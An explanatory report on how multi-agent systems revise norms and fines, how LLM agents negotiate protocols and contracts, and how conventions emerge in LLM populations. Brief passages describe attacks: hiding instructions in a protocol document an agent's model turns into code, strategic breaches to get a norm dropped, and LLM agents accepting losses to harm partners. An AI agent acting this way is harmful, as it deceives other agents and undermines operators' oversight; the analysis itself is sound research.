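Revising fines is easier to automate than rewording norms, because the software only has to choose a number. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) combined the Bayesian network with estimates of what agents want. The paper's two search strategies found suitable fines for a single norm faster than strategies that ignored this information.

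A fuller version of the method handles several norms at once, using an estimate of the most that each type of agent would pay to break each norm. In one simulated population, a quarter of the cars would pay up to 2 units, a quarter would pay up to 1, and half would pay nothing. With no fine, any car might break the norm. A fine of 1 leaves at most half the cars with a reason to break it, a fine of 2 leaves at most a quarter, and a fine of 3 leaves none. Actual breaches may be rarer, since dense traffic can prevent a car from speeding. The software picks the set of fines closest to the current one that should move breaches in the desired direction, enforces it, measures the result and repeats until the system meets its target.

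The test used a two-lane ring road with two norms, a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The operator wanted cars to complete the loop in reasonable time and few to stand still. Each norm could carry a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3, set separately for two situations: light traffic with an obstacle on the road, and dense traffic without one. This gives 256 combinations. The test had 12 versions, with different limits and mixes of drivers, and between 3 and 96 combinations met the target in each.

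The best of six search strategies worked out the changes to all the norms together and needed between 2 and 12 revisions on average, depending on the version. The weakest worked out each change as if the other norms would stay the same, then changed all the norms at once. It needed up to 52 revisions on average. In the hardest version, one run took 218.

In that version only 3 of the 256 combinations worked. A random search that never repeated a combination would need about 63 revisions on average. The best strategy needed about 12, so it was roughly five times faster. The researchers' figures imply that it was about twenty times faster, because they calculated that a random search would have to explore 98.8 per cent of the combinations, compared with 5 per cent for their best strategy. They had used the share of combinations that fail as the share a random search would try before it succeeded.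 In the easiest version, where 96 combinations worked, a random search would need fewer than two revisions, so the software could hardly do better.

Twelve revisions are easy to try in a simulation, but on a live system real owners have to work under each one, and all but the last fail to meet the target. If the operator needs a week to measure each set of fines, 12 revisions take about three months and 218 take more than four years. With every change, the operator also has to decide how to treat jobs begun under the old rule. The operator could try changes on a simulated copy first, as researchers do when they search for whole constitutions offline, but the copy would have to predict how the companies respond.

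This is hard to predict because the method assumes that the operator's estimates are accurate and the agents' preferences stay the same. If the operator asks the companies what they would pay to jump the queue, they have reason to understate the amount. A company that would pay €100 but declares €20 may face a fine of €21, and will pay it to jump the queue. The software would detect the breaches and raise the fine, but only after another round of measurement, and by then the company may have changed its agent.

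### Learning rules from recorded behaviour

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to revise norms without knowing the agents' preferences. The software collects complete records of behaviour, such as a car's journey along a highway. A person or another program labels each record as good or bad for the system's objectives. The software then looks for a norm that agents break in the bad records but not in the good ones.

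The four journeys below are invented examples. Each norm either allows or forbids a journey, and the first norm gets two of the four wrong.

| Journey | Label | No vehicle above 70 km/h | No truck above 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 65 km/h | Good | Allows | Allows |
| Truck at 65 km/h | Bad | Allows (wrong) | Forbids |
| Car at 80 km/h | Good | Forbids (wrong) | Allows |
| Truck at 80 km/h | Bad | Forbids | Forbids |

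The software can also change where on the highway a norm starts and stops applying. Deciding whether any norm fits all the labels is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore look for a norm that makes fewer mistakes than the current one. In a traffic simulation with journeys labeled by carbon dioxide emissions and travel time, the revised norms separated good journeys from bad ones significantly more accurately than the originals.

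This approach lets the operator pursue objectives that agents could not follow as orders. A norm against collisions would help little, because collisions also depend on other drivers and the weather, but the data may show that a speed limit prevents most of them. However, the recorded journeys come from drivers who were subject to the old norm. If truck owners respond to a lower limit by sending more trucks, a norm that sorted the old journeys perfectly may still increase emissions.

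The software also treats the labels as correct, so it will pursue even a badly chosen objective. Suppose the operator of the shared processor labels an hour as good whenever the average wait is under 20 minutes. If nine jobs wait 5 minutes each and one waits two hours, the average is 16.5 minutes and the hour counts as good, even if the same company waits two hours every time. A second objective that capped the longest wait would reveal the problem, but somebody has to ask for it. Companies that are happy to let an operator adjust the rules may still want a vote on the objectives.

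### Creating rules from conflicts

All the methods so far begin with an existing rule. IRON, a system that Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, presented in 2013, can begin with none. It watches for conflicts, such as collisions between cars at a junction, and repeats these steps:

1. It compares the latest view of each junction with the one before and checks for a conflict.
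2. If it finds one, it creates a norm for agents in the situation that led to it. After a collision with a car from the left, for example, the norm might oblige a driver who sees such a car to stop. IRON bases the new norm on what worked in similar situations.
3. It records what happens when agents obey each norm and when they break it.
4. It merges, splits or switches off norms according to these records.
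5. It gives the agents the current set of norms.

The third step depends on two measures, which Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, describe in more detail:

effectiveness = times agents obeyed without a conflict ÷ times they obeyed

necessity = times agents broke the norm and a conflict followed ÷ times they broke it

Suppose IRON runs on the shared processor, where a conflict is a missed deadline. It has created a norm against starting a job of more than an hour when another agent's job is due within the hour. Agents obey the norm 50 times, and 47 of those times nobody misses a deadline, so its effectiveness is 0.94. They break it 20 times, and 4 of those breaches lead to a missed deadline, so its necessity is 0.2. If the operator requires a necessity of at least 0.3, IRON switches the norm off, even though it is effective,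 because agents usually avoid missed deadlines without it.

IRON keeps its list of norms short by merging them. For example, it can replace separate norms about giving way to ambulances, police cars and fire engines with one about emergency vehicles. If the general norm performs badly, IRON restores the specific ones and checks each of them. An earlier method from the same group generalised on very little evidence, and it kept changing the norms unless agents almost always obeyed. IRON produced sets with 30 to 70 per cent fewer norms than that method, and it could still find stable norms when agents broke them in up to half of their decisions.

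IRON creates a norm only after a conflict, so it suits small accidents that happen often. An operator would not want to wait for a first leak of customer data before adding a rule against it.

IRON also needs agents to break a norm sometimes, because it uses breaches to measure whether the norm is necessary. If every agent obeys, or if blocking code makes breaches impossible, the operator can't tell whether the norm still does any good. Blocking an act for safety therefore means giving up this evidence, which is sensible when a breach could be disastrous but not when it would only cause a short delay.

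The agents in the IRON tests broke norms at random and faced no sanctions. Agents with interests of their own would choose when to break them. A company might break a norm against starting long jobs close to other agents' deadlines, but only when it knows that those agents' jobs are nearly finished. Its breaches would cause few conflicts, so the norm's measured necessity would fall and IRON would drop it. The company could then start long jobs whenever it liked. If deadlines were missed again, IRON could bring the norm back, but a patient company could get it dropped again in the same way.

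Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, address the agents' incentives more directly. They look for norms that coordinate the system and that rational agents are likely to adopt out of self-interest, so compliance depends less on goodwill. The problem of objectives remains, since a norm that all the agents willingly follow may still be bad for people outside the system.

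### Whether a newcomer can work out the rules

Frequent revision makes it harder for agents that arrive later to learn the rules. Suppose a fifth company sends its agent to the processor, and nobody tells the agent which rules apply. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, ask when such an agent could infer the rules from what it sees.

A system may need norms that depend on what has happened before. For example, a producer may be able to serve only one customer at a time while two customers keep asking. A fixed norm against serving either customer leaves that customer waiting forever. With no norm, the producer may happen to serve the same customer every time. A norm that makes the producer alternate guarantees that both get served, but what it forbids depends on which customer was served last, even when the same two customers are asking.

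Deciding whether any set of norms of this kind can achieve a given objective is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the system and the objective. For fixed norms, the problem is NP-complete. Operators of large systems therefore have a reason to learn by trial, although they lose the guarantee a proof would give.

The newcomer, in their model, has a list of rule sets that might be in force and sees only part of what the other agents do. Huang and colleagues separate two problems:

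- Will the newcomer eventually identify the rules, however it behaves? A computer can answer this in polynomial time, which is usually manageable.
- Is there at least one way for the newcomer to behave that would let it identify them? This is PSPACE-complete, which means that a computer can answer it with a moderate amount of memory, but nobody knows a method that is fast in general.

The second problem is harder because the computer has to keep track of every history that fits what the newcomer has seen so far, and the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially. For the first problem, it searches for just two endless histories, under different rules, that look the same to the newcomer.

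Sometimes the answer to both questions is no. In their example, adapted to the shared processor, a newcomer doesn't know whether the chair keeps a first-come, first-served queue or gives each agent a turn in a fixed rotation. If every agent asks again as soon as it has been served, both rules can produce the same order forever (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and so on). The newcomer then can't tell which rule the chair is using, however long it watches.

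A newcomer can tell a queue from a rotation by withdrawing its request and asking again, because a queue sends it to the back, whereas a rotation keeps its place. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, it has to do this at least twice. Newcomers are still not certain to learn which rule is in use, since an agent that never withdraws never finds out. If the rotation instead skipped every other agent, any newcomer would eventually recognise it from the order of service.

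These results assume that agents cannot break the rules and that the rules stay the same while the newcomer is working them out. If agents sometimes cheat, a newcomer might mistake a breach for a different rule, and if the operator changes the rules every week, the newcomer might have to start again before it has finished. The obvious remedy is to publish the current rules and fines, with a version number and the date of the last change. IRON already gives agents its current norms, and Dell'Anna and colleagues' enforcement software gives them the sanctions as well. A newcomer that doubts the published version can still withdraw a request and see where the chair puts it.

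## How agents negotiate protocols and contracts with each other

Two agents can reach an agreement without a vote or an operator, but they need a common language. From the early 1990s, developers provided fixed ones, first KQML, with message types such as "ask" and "tell", and then its successor, FIPA ACL. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Message Passing* that these languages gave messages precise meanings but depended on hand-built vocabularies, which often made them too rigid for open-ended work.

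Language-model agents can start in plain English and design a stricter message format later. Once two agents share a format, neither gains much by abandoning it. Agents can also agree on what each of them will do, but these agreements are harder to keep because an agent may do better by breaking its promise, such as a promise to let another agent's job go first.

### From conversation to protocol document

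Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, presented the Agora protocol. It is a meta-protocol, which means a protocol by which agents agree on the communication protocol they will use. (Artikis used the same term for amendment procedures.) Natural language can express almost anything, but running a language model for every message is expensive. A fixed format is cheap to run, but somebody has to design and program it. Under the Agora protocol, the agents do that work themselves, and only for messages they send often:

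1. Two agents begin in natural language, and a language model handles each message.
2. If they keep exchanging the same kind of message, they negotiate a format and write it down in a protocol document, a plain-text description of everything an agent needs to use the format.
3. Each agent can have its language model write a routine, an ordinary program that handles messages in this format without the model. One side may do this while the other keeps using its model.
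4. From then on, the sender attaches the document's hash, a short code computed from the text, along with a list of places where the receiver can download the document. A receiver that cannot use the document rejects the message.
5. If a routine fails, the agents go back to natural language.

In one example, an agent for a London tour company asks a weather service's agent for forecasts. After a short negotiation, they agree that the tour company's agent will send a date and a location, and the weather service's agent will reply with the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of the words "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy".

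Changing a single character of a protocol document gives it a new hash, so every revision is a new document. An agent can support both the old and new versions while its partners switch. Identifying documents by hash protects agents from changes made without their knowledge, but it can also leave a network with several formats for the same job.

### Whether negotiation pays

Negotiating the weather format and writing the routines cost 0.043 dollars in model fees, while an average exchange in natural language cost 0.020 dollars. If each exchange through the routines costs *c* dollars, the agents save money after *n* exchanges when

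0.020*n* > 0.043 + *cn*, or *n* > 0.043 ÷ (0.020 − *c*).

If *c* is almost zero, *n* has to exceed 2.15, so the format pays for itself on the third use. If *c* were one cent, it would take five uses. The agents lose money if they have to revise the format before then. For example, if the weather service reorganised its data after every second request, they would save money by staying with English.

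Marro and colleagues also ran a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent requests, such as booking a room or ordering food, to 15 agents that provided services. An assistant looked for an existing protocol after three exchanges of the same kind with one service, and opened a negotiation after five. A service asked for a negotiation after ten natural-language exchanges with any of the assistants. The agents stored finished protocol documents in three shared databases, which passed copies to one another. Handling 1,000 requests cost 7.67 dollars, compared with 36.23 dollars using only natural language.

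Even with the protocols, natural language accounted for 54 per cent of the cost. Checking whether an existing document suited the task made up 22 per cent, writing the routines 17 per cent, and negotiation only 6 per cent. Some agents developed similar protocols independently because the databases did not share everything at once. In a larger network, finding a suitable existing protocol could cost far more than negotiating a new one.

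The demonstration shows that the method can save money under favorable conditions. The researchers connected the agents by hand and chose the thresholds for negotiating, and every request took a single round of communication. They compared the two networks' costs but not the quality of their answers. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are much weaker than those available in 2026, so current agents would probably negotiate more reliably.

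The network also had no hostile agents. A language model reads a stranger's protocol document and turns it into code, so an attacker could hide instructions in the document. A less obvious attack would be to propose a format that requires more data than the task needs. The receiver's routine would then send the extra data every time, with no model reading the messages.

### Testing an agreement before using it

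Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar meta-protocol layer in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*. One agent states what it needs in natural language and suggests some formats. The other accepts, refuses or makes a counter-proposal, and they continue until they agree or give up. Each agent then generates its own code. Before using the code for real work, they agree on test data and debug their programs together. If their needs change, they repeat the whole process.

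The Agora protocol does not require this joint test, which would catch many mistakes early. Suppose two companies' agents agree on a format for trading time on the shared processor. If one writes the length of a job in minutes and the other reads it as seconds, a single test job will reveal the error. But if one reports how long a job usually takes and the other expects the longest it could take, any test job that finishes within the reported time will pass.

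Chang and colleagues suggest that agents save and share the results of their negotiations so that others can skip the work. They leave open how to reward agents for sharing and how a network should settle on one version. The agents that negotiate do the work, while everyone else benefits, including their competitors, so each has a reason to let another go first. Some agents might share their results anyway, because sharing early lets them choose a format that suits their own systems. The network would then have a shared format, but latecomers would have to adapt to it.

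There is little evidence that either meta-protocol is widely used. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) compared nine open-source protocols and found that only these two let agents negotiate formats at run time. The others, including the publicly maintained MCP and A2A, offer predefined formats. Sander and colleagues describe Agora as not ready for production. They used GitHub stars as a sign of adoption, though stars measure developers' interest better than actual use, and report checking the sites in July 2025.

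They also argue that negotiation severely reduces efficiency, because it takes extra time and model calls. They did not measure this, and Marro and colleagues' figures suggest that negotiation improves efficiency for messages that agents send often. Both claims can hold if agents negotiate only when they expect to reuse the format. An agent that wrongly expects to reuse a format loses a few cents, though the delay may matter more.

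### What a hash guarantees

Two agents that refer to the same hash can be confident that they have the same text. The Agora protocol uses the SHA-1 hash function, which is no longer fully reliable for this purpose. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so agents that deal with strangers should use a newer function.

Agents can have the same text and still interpret it differently. The weather document defines "temperature" as the predicted temperature for that day in degrees Celsius, but does not specify whether this is the high, low or average. If the weather service sends the average and the tour company reads it as the high, the hashes match, every message has the right form, and neither routine fails. The agents therefore have no reason to return to natural language, where they might have discovered the problem.

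Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether a message arrives, whether the receiver can parse it, and whether both sides mean the same thing by it. In their example, a customer asks to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but most of the 18 protocols in their survey give agents no built-in way to do so. Developers then have to handle ambiguity in prompts or custom code, which makes the systems harder to connect.

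Agora is one of the few protocols they credit with explicitly supporting clarification, shared context and verification. These ratings come mainly from specifications and stated design goals, so they do not show how well agents clear up misunderstandings in practice. The credit for clarification also fits the negotiation better than the routines that follow it. Once the agents switch to routines, they save money by leaving out the language model, but without it they could not have asked about Springfield. Sending one message in fifty through the model as a check would recover some of this ability. At two cents per check, this would add an average of 0.04 cents per message.

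Some misunderstandings also benefit one side. On a processor that serves short jobs first, a company that reports the usual length of its jobs will move ahead of one that reports the longest possible length. Both can claim to follow the document, and the first company has no reason to ask what "length" means. Better wording helps, but the agents also need a reason to keep their agreement.

### Contracts that change what an action earns

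Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, supply that reason by changing the payoffs. Their contracts leave every agent free to act as it likes but transfer reward between agents depending on what they do. Formally, a contract θ assigns a transfer θ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) to each agent *i* for every state *s* of the system and every combination of actions *a*. The transfers always add up to zero, so one agent's payment is another's income. While the contract is in force, agent *i* receives

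*R*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) + θ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*),

where *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is its ordinary reward. One agent proposes the contract, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts. A contract may also include a payment for signing.

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. To apply their numbers to the shared processor, suppose two companies each have a long job. Each can run its job in one block or split it into pieces so that the other's work can run in between. The payoffs are hours of delay, written as negative numbers. Under the contract, a company that runs its job in one block pays the other the equivalent of 1.5 hours.

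| Company A | Company B | Payoffs without contract (A, B) | Payoffs with contract (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | Splits | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Splits | One block | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| One block | Splits | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| One block | One block | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, each company does better by running its job in one block, whatever the other does, so both lose 2 hours. The contract makes splitting the better choice for each company. If B splits, A loses 1 hour by splitting and 1.5 by not splitting. If B runs one block, A loses 1.5 hours by splitting and 2 by not splitting. Both companies should therefore accept the contract, which halves their delay. Any payment above 1 hour would make splitting the better choice, because a company otherwise gains 1 hour by not splitting.

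### What the theorem promises

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind can resolve any social dilemma in their model. Every stable outcome gives the agents the highest possible total reward, provided that

- all agents can observe the state of the system, and the contract can depend on the state and on everyone's actions
- the available contracts include all transfers up to the most reward an agent could collect over the whole game
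- only one agent makes proposals, and every agent can veto them
- the transfers happen automatically once everyone has accepted.

A stable outcome here is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game, even in situations that never arise if all agents follow their plans. This rules out empty threats, such as threatening to refuse to split jobs when splitting has become the better choice.

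In the proof, the proposer picks the plan with the highest total reward, sets penalties that deter anyone from departing from it, and charges each of the others a signing fee equal to what they gain from the contract. Because the proposer keeps the entire gain, it does best when the total is as large as possible. On the shared processor, company B loses 2 hours if it refuses the contract and 1 hour if both companies split their jobs, so company A can charge B the equivalent of 1 hour for signing. A then has no net loss, and B loses 2 hours, the same as with no contract.

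The contract is efficient, but B may well think it unfair. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, although this may lower the total reward. Giving B a turn to propose might also make the arrangement fairer, but the theorem can fail when more than one agent makes proposals. If B will propose tomorrow, it will offer A only slightly more than A could get by refusing. A then has a reason to raise what it would get by refusing, perhaps by filling the queue with its own jobs today, even if this wastes everybody's time. The theorem still holds if the same agent proposes every time, but this restriction would be hard to defend on the shared processor, where every company would expect to propose contracts.

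### Agents that learn to use contracts

The theorem describes what perfectly rational agents would do. To see whether agents could learn to behave this way, Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents with reinforcement learning, in which agents repeat a task and adjust their behaviour according to the reward. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody removes waste from a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. The contract let agents transfer some of their reward to others for each piece of waste removed.

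In another game, an ambulance approached a junction behind slower cars. Each moment of delay cost the ambulance 100 units and each car only 1. No car would give way without payment, but the ambulance could gain by paying them to.

The researchers compared contracts with three alternatives: training each agent to serve itself, letting agents give each other reward without commitment, and training one central controller to maximise total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts produced the highest possible total for all three group sizes. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, standard training with contracts did worse, possibly because agents had to judge a contract before they had learned how to behave under it.

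In a modified method, the agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then learned to propose and accept them. In the more complex games, this method matched or beat the central controller in every case except a two-agent apple-harvesting game, where the agents had so much space that they barely got in each other's way. Selfish agents did best there, which suggests that contracts help little without a real conflict.

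The researchers designed a contract for each game, and these agents chose only a number in it, such as the payment for each piece of waste. The simulation collected every payment automatically. Companies using such contracts would need someone to check what each agent did and to move the money.

### Contracts between language-model agents

Language-model agents seem to need such arrangements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, and without any supporting mechanism the models consistently refused to cooperate. It then tried repeated play, reputations, contracts, and a mediator that players could choose to have act for them. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models. The paper also proves that each mechanism makes cooperation possible for rational players. This is weaker than Christoffersen and colleagues'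 result that every stable outcome is the best one.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate their own terms. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left. In one version, players can promise to spend their own chips on each other's later steps, but they can break these promises.

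On some boards, the red player can reach the goal alone but the blue player needs help. Suppose blue needs one red chip, and each player starts with 16 chips and needs six steps. Without helping, red scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70 and blue scores nothing. If red pays for one of blue's steps, red's score falls to 65, while blue reaches the goal with 11 chips left and scores 75. Red therefore has no reason to help unless it gets something in return. If blue agrees to pay red 10 points on reaching the goal, both gain, with red scoring 75 and blue 65. Red also has a reason to provide the promised help, because blue pays nothing if blue gets stuck.

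Wyse and colleagues found that such contracts can produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5, but each played only against a copy of itself, so the results provide little evidence about agents from rival companies. They also compared contracts that software carries out with contracts in ordinary language. For the ordinary-language contracts, another language model read the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. Such an agreement can cover cases that the players did not list, but it gives considerable power to whoever chooses the model that judges.

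A contract also has to last long enough for the parties to rely on it. In what economists call the hold-up problem, one party invests early and the other then demands better terms. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied this in 1,440 contract games between buyers and sellers under five sets of terms. The failure reported in its title is a reason to be cautious about letting agents revise everything. If a company adapts its software because another has promised it morning slots, it needs some assurance that the other will not reopen the deal once the work is done.

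### Third parties

All these studies measure a contract by its effect on the players. On the shared processor, the contract to split jobs saves companies A and B 1 hour each. Suppose a third company had been using the gaps between their long jobs, and the pieces of the split jobs now fill those gaps. If the third company's delay rises from 2 hours to 5, the total for the three companies rises from 6 hours to 7. A and B would still sign, and the result would still be the best possible under the theorem, because the third company is not in their game.

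Cooperation between agents can cost a third party money, as in the Traveler's Dilemma, one of Tewolde and colleagues' four dilemmas. Two players each claim between 2 and 5 dollars. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, with 2 dollars added for the lower claimant and 2 deducted from the higher. Rational players undercut each other until both claim 2 dollars, while players who cooperate can both claim 5. In the usual story, the players are travellers whose luggage an airline has lost, and the airline pays the claims, so their cooperation raises its bill from 4 dollars to 10. Sellers that agree not to undercut each other also make their customers pay more, so an operator should not assume that more cooperation between agents is always better.

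Protocol documents also affect agents and people who had no part in negotiating them. Agents that take a document from a shared database can refuse it or propose another, but people whose data passes between the agents cannot. Sander and colleagues found that privacy safeguards and ways to enforce policies were largely missing from all nine protocols they studied.

One solution is to require the consent of everyone a contract affects. In the processor example, A and B gain 2 hours between them and the third company loses 3, so A and B could not compensate it, and the contract would rightly fail. If the third company lost only 1 hour, they could compensate it and still gain. But each affected owner could hold out for a larger payment, so with hundreds of them hardly any contract would pass. An operator could instead ban contracts that slow down other users' jobs. To enforce the ban, it would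 have to require agents to register their contracts so that it could see what they had agreed.

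## How norms form without a decision

A contract binds only the agents that have agreed to it, but agents can also come to act alike without anyone proposing or accepting anything. On the shared processor, the four companies' agents might all start calling jobs under ten minutes "short". They might also all start leaving a gap after each long job so that other agents can run theirs. The shared word is a convention, and an agent loses nothing by using it. Leaving a gap is a norm in a social dilemma, because it delays the agent's own work and each agent would prefer that only the others did it.

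Researchers often use "norm" both for a convention, such as a shared word, and for a rule that requires agents to give something up. This makes some results sound stronger than they are. In experiments, language-model agents readily agree on a word, but there is much less evidence that they come to follow the second kind of norm in the same way.

### How a word spreads

The usual model of a spreading convention is the naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, describe its standard form. Agents meet in random pairs, and each keeps a list of words for the same thing, which is empty at the start. In each meeting:

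1. One agent, the speaker, says a word picked at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the other agent, the hearer, has that word on its list, both agents delete all their other words.
3. If the hearer does not have the word, it adds it.

Suppose the agents of companies A, B, C and D need a word for a job that takes less than ten minutes. The table shows each agent's list after each meeting.

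| Meeting | What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A says "short" to B | short | short | – | – |
| 2 | C says "quick" to D | short | short | quick | quick |
| 3 | B says "short" to C | short | short | quick, short | quick |
| 4 | D says "quick" to A | short, quick | short | quick, short | quick |
| 5 | C says "short" to A | short | short | short | quick |
| 6 | B says "short" to D | short | short | short | quick, short |
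| 7 | A says "short" to D | short | short | short | short |

After seven meetings all four agents use the same word, though each saw only its own meetings. They settled on that word by chance, since C could just as easily have said "quick" in meeting 5. A and C would then have kept only "quick", and B would have been the only agent still using "short".

In the 1990s the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz reached a similar result with a different rule. Their agents remembered what each of two actions had recently earned them and switched when the other action had earned more. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that in simple games where agents gain by choosing the same action, a population following this rule will almost certainly reach a convention if it plays for long enough, and will then keep it.

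In both models, a programmer wrote the learning rule. A language-model agent reads a record of past meetings and produces an answer without such a rule, so only an experiment can show whether a group of these agents will converge.

### Language-model agents in the naming game

Ashery and colleagues ran that experiment with populations of 24 agents. Every agent in a population used the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three 70-billion-parameter Llama models from Meta (Llama 2, 3 and 3.1). In each meeting, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. An agent's prompt included both players' choices and the points from its last five meetings. The researchers did not tell agents that they belonged to a wider population or that their partners kept changing, and gave no reward for agreement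 across the whole group. The software shuffled the list every time so that no letter had the advantage of always appearing first.

Populations of all four models settled on a single letter, all except Llama 2 within 15 "population rounds". If a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the group's later work, 15 rounds is 360 meetings, or about 30 for each agent. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did populations that chose from all 26 letters.

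Ashery and colleagues report that the agents often treated their partner as an opponent, although the prompt called the game a partnership, and sometimes accepted a loss to lower the partner's score. The agents still reached agreement in this game, where harming the partner gained them nothing, but agents built by rival companies may have better reasons to harm each other.

### A preference that no single agent had

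Some letters won far more often than others, although the letters are interchangeable. Part of the reason is that when Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly began with A, and the population settled on A. But some letters won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference, which Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

In the clearest test, agents chose between only two letters, Q and M. The researchers first recorded which letter agents chose with an empty memory, then ran 40 populations of each model. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment on changing an existing convention.

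| Model | Single agents choosing M | Populations settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The single-agent figure for Llama 2 assumes the 10,000 trials the researchers report, although the two counts they give add up to only 9,100.

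The bias comes from how agents react to their early meetings. A Llama 3.1 agent that matched its first partner repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that failed to match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Agents treated the two letters alike until they had failed twice. An agent that failed with M and then Q went back to M in 84.8 per cent of cases, but one that failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1 per cent. Because of small differences like this, later agents met M more often, matched on it more often and kept it.

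The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its split was 26 to 14, and a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time, so the result could be chance. The 24 to 16 split for Llama 3 with the letters F and J could also be chance. For Llama 3 and 3.1 with Q and M, chance is not a plausible explanation.

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied how group size matters. They obtained the probability that a model would choose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate populations much larger than they could practically run with the models themselves. They tested eleven pairs of words on Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. Interactions between agents could strengthen or reverse a preference that single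 agents had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay".

Larger populations were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose with size from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and finally 100. Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for a population so large that luck averages out:

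d*x*<sub>*k*</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>*k*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of agents whose memory holds history *k*, and *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with history *i* ends up with history *k* after meeting an agent with history *j*. The first term counts agents that leave history *k* after a new meeting, and the second counts agents that arrive at it. The equation has no random element, so the starting point determines where the population ends up. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can still make the less favoured word the norm.

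The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. An operator therefore learns little from testing one agent, and may be misled by a pilot with ten. The outcome can also differ between models. Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies. Neither study mixed models in one population, so the results don't show which word the four companies' agents would choose if each company used a different model.

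### How few agents can change a convention

The last two columns of the table show how many agents it took to replace an established letter. Ashery and colleagues began with a population in which every agent remembered only the established letter, then made some of the agents "committed", so that they always played the other letter. The convention counted as overturned once 95 per cent of recent meetings succeeded. For most models, the committed agents had 30 population rounds to overturn it.

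In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the group's norm, and theoretical estimates range from 10 to 40 per cent. The share needed varied much more among the language models. One committed agent in 48 could turn a Llama 3 population away from Q, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. A Llama 2 population gave up M only when a majority of its agents, 16 out of 24, were committed.

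These counts are rough. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, in a larger population whose agents remembered three meetings instead of five, so the comparison with the other models is not clean. A smaller group might also succeed with more than 30 rounds.

Even so, a convention lacks the protection that a voting rule gives. In Artikis's procedure, the designer sets the majority needed for a change, and every agent can look it up. Nobody sets the threshold for changing a convention. It depends on which model the agents run on and which convention is already in place. An agent can also change a convention without announcing that it is trying to. On the shared processor, one company could program its agent to call every job under an hour "short", whatever other agents call it. If short jobs go first, the company gains from each agent that adopts that meaning.

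The experiment doesn't show whether this would work, because Q and M were worth the same to everybody. The other companies would lose by giving way, so they might hold out longer than agents with nothing at stake.

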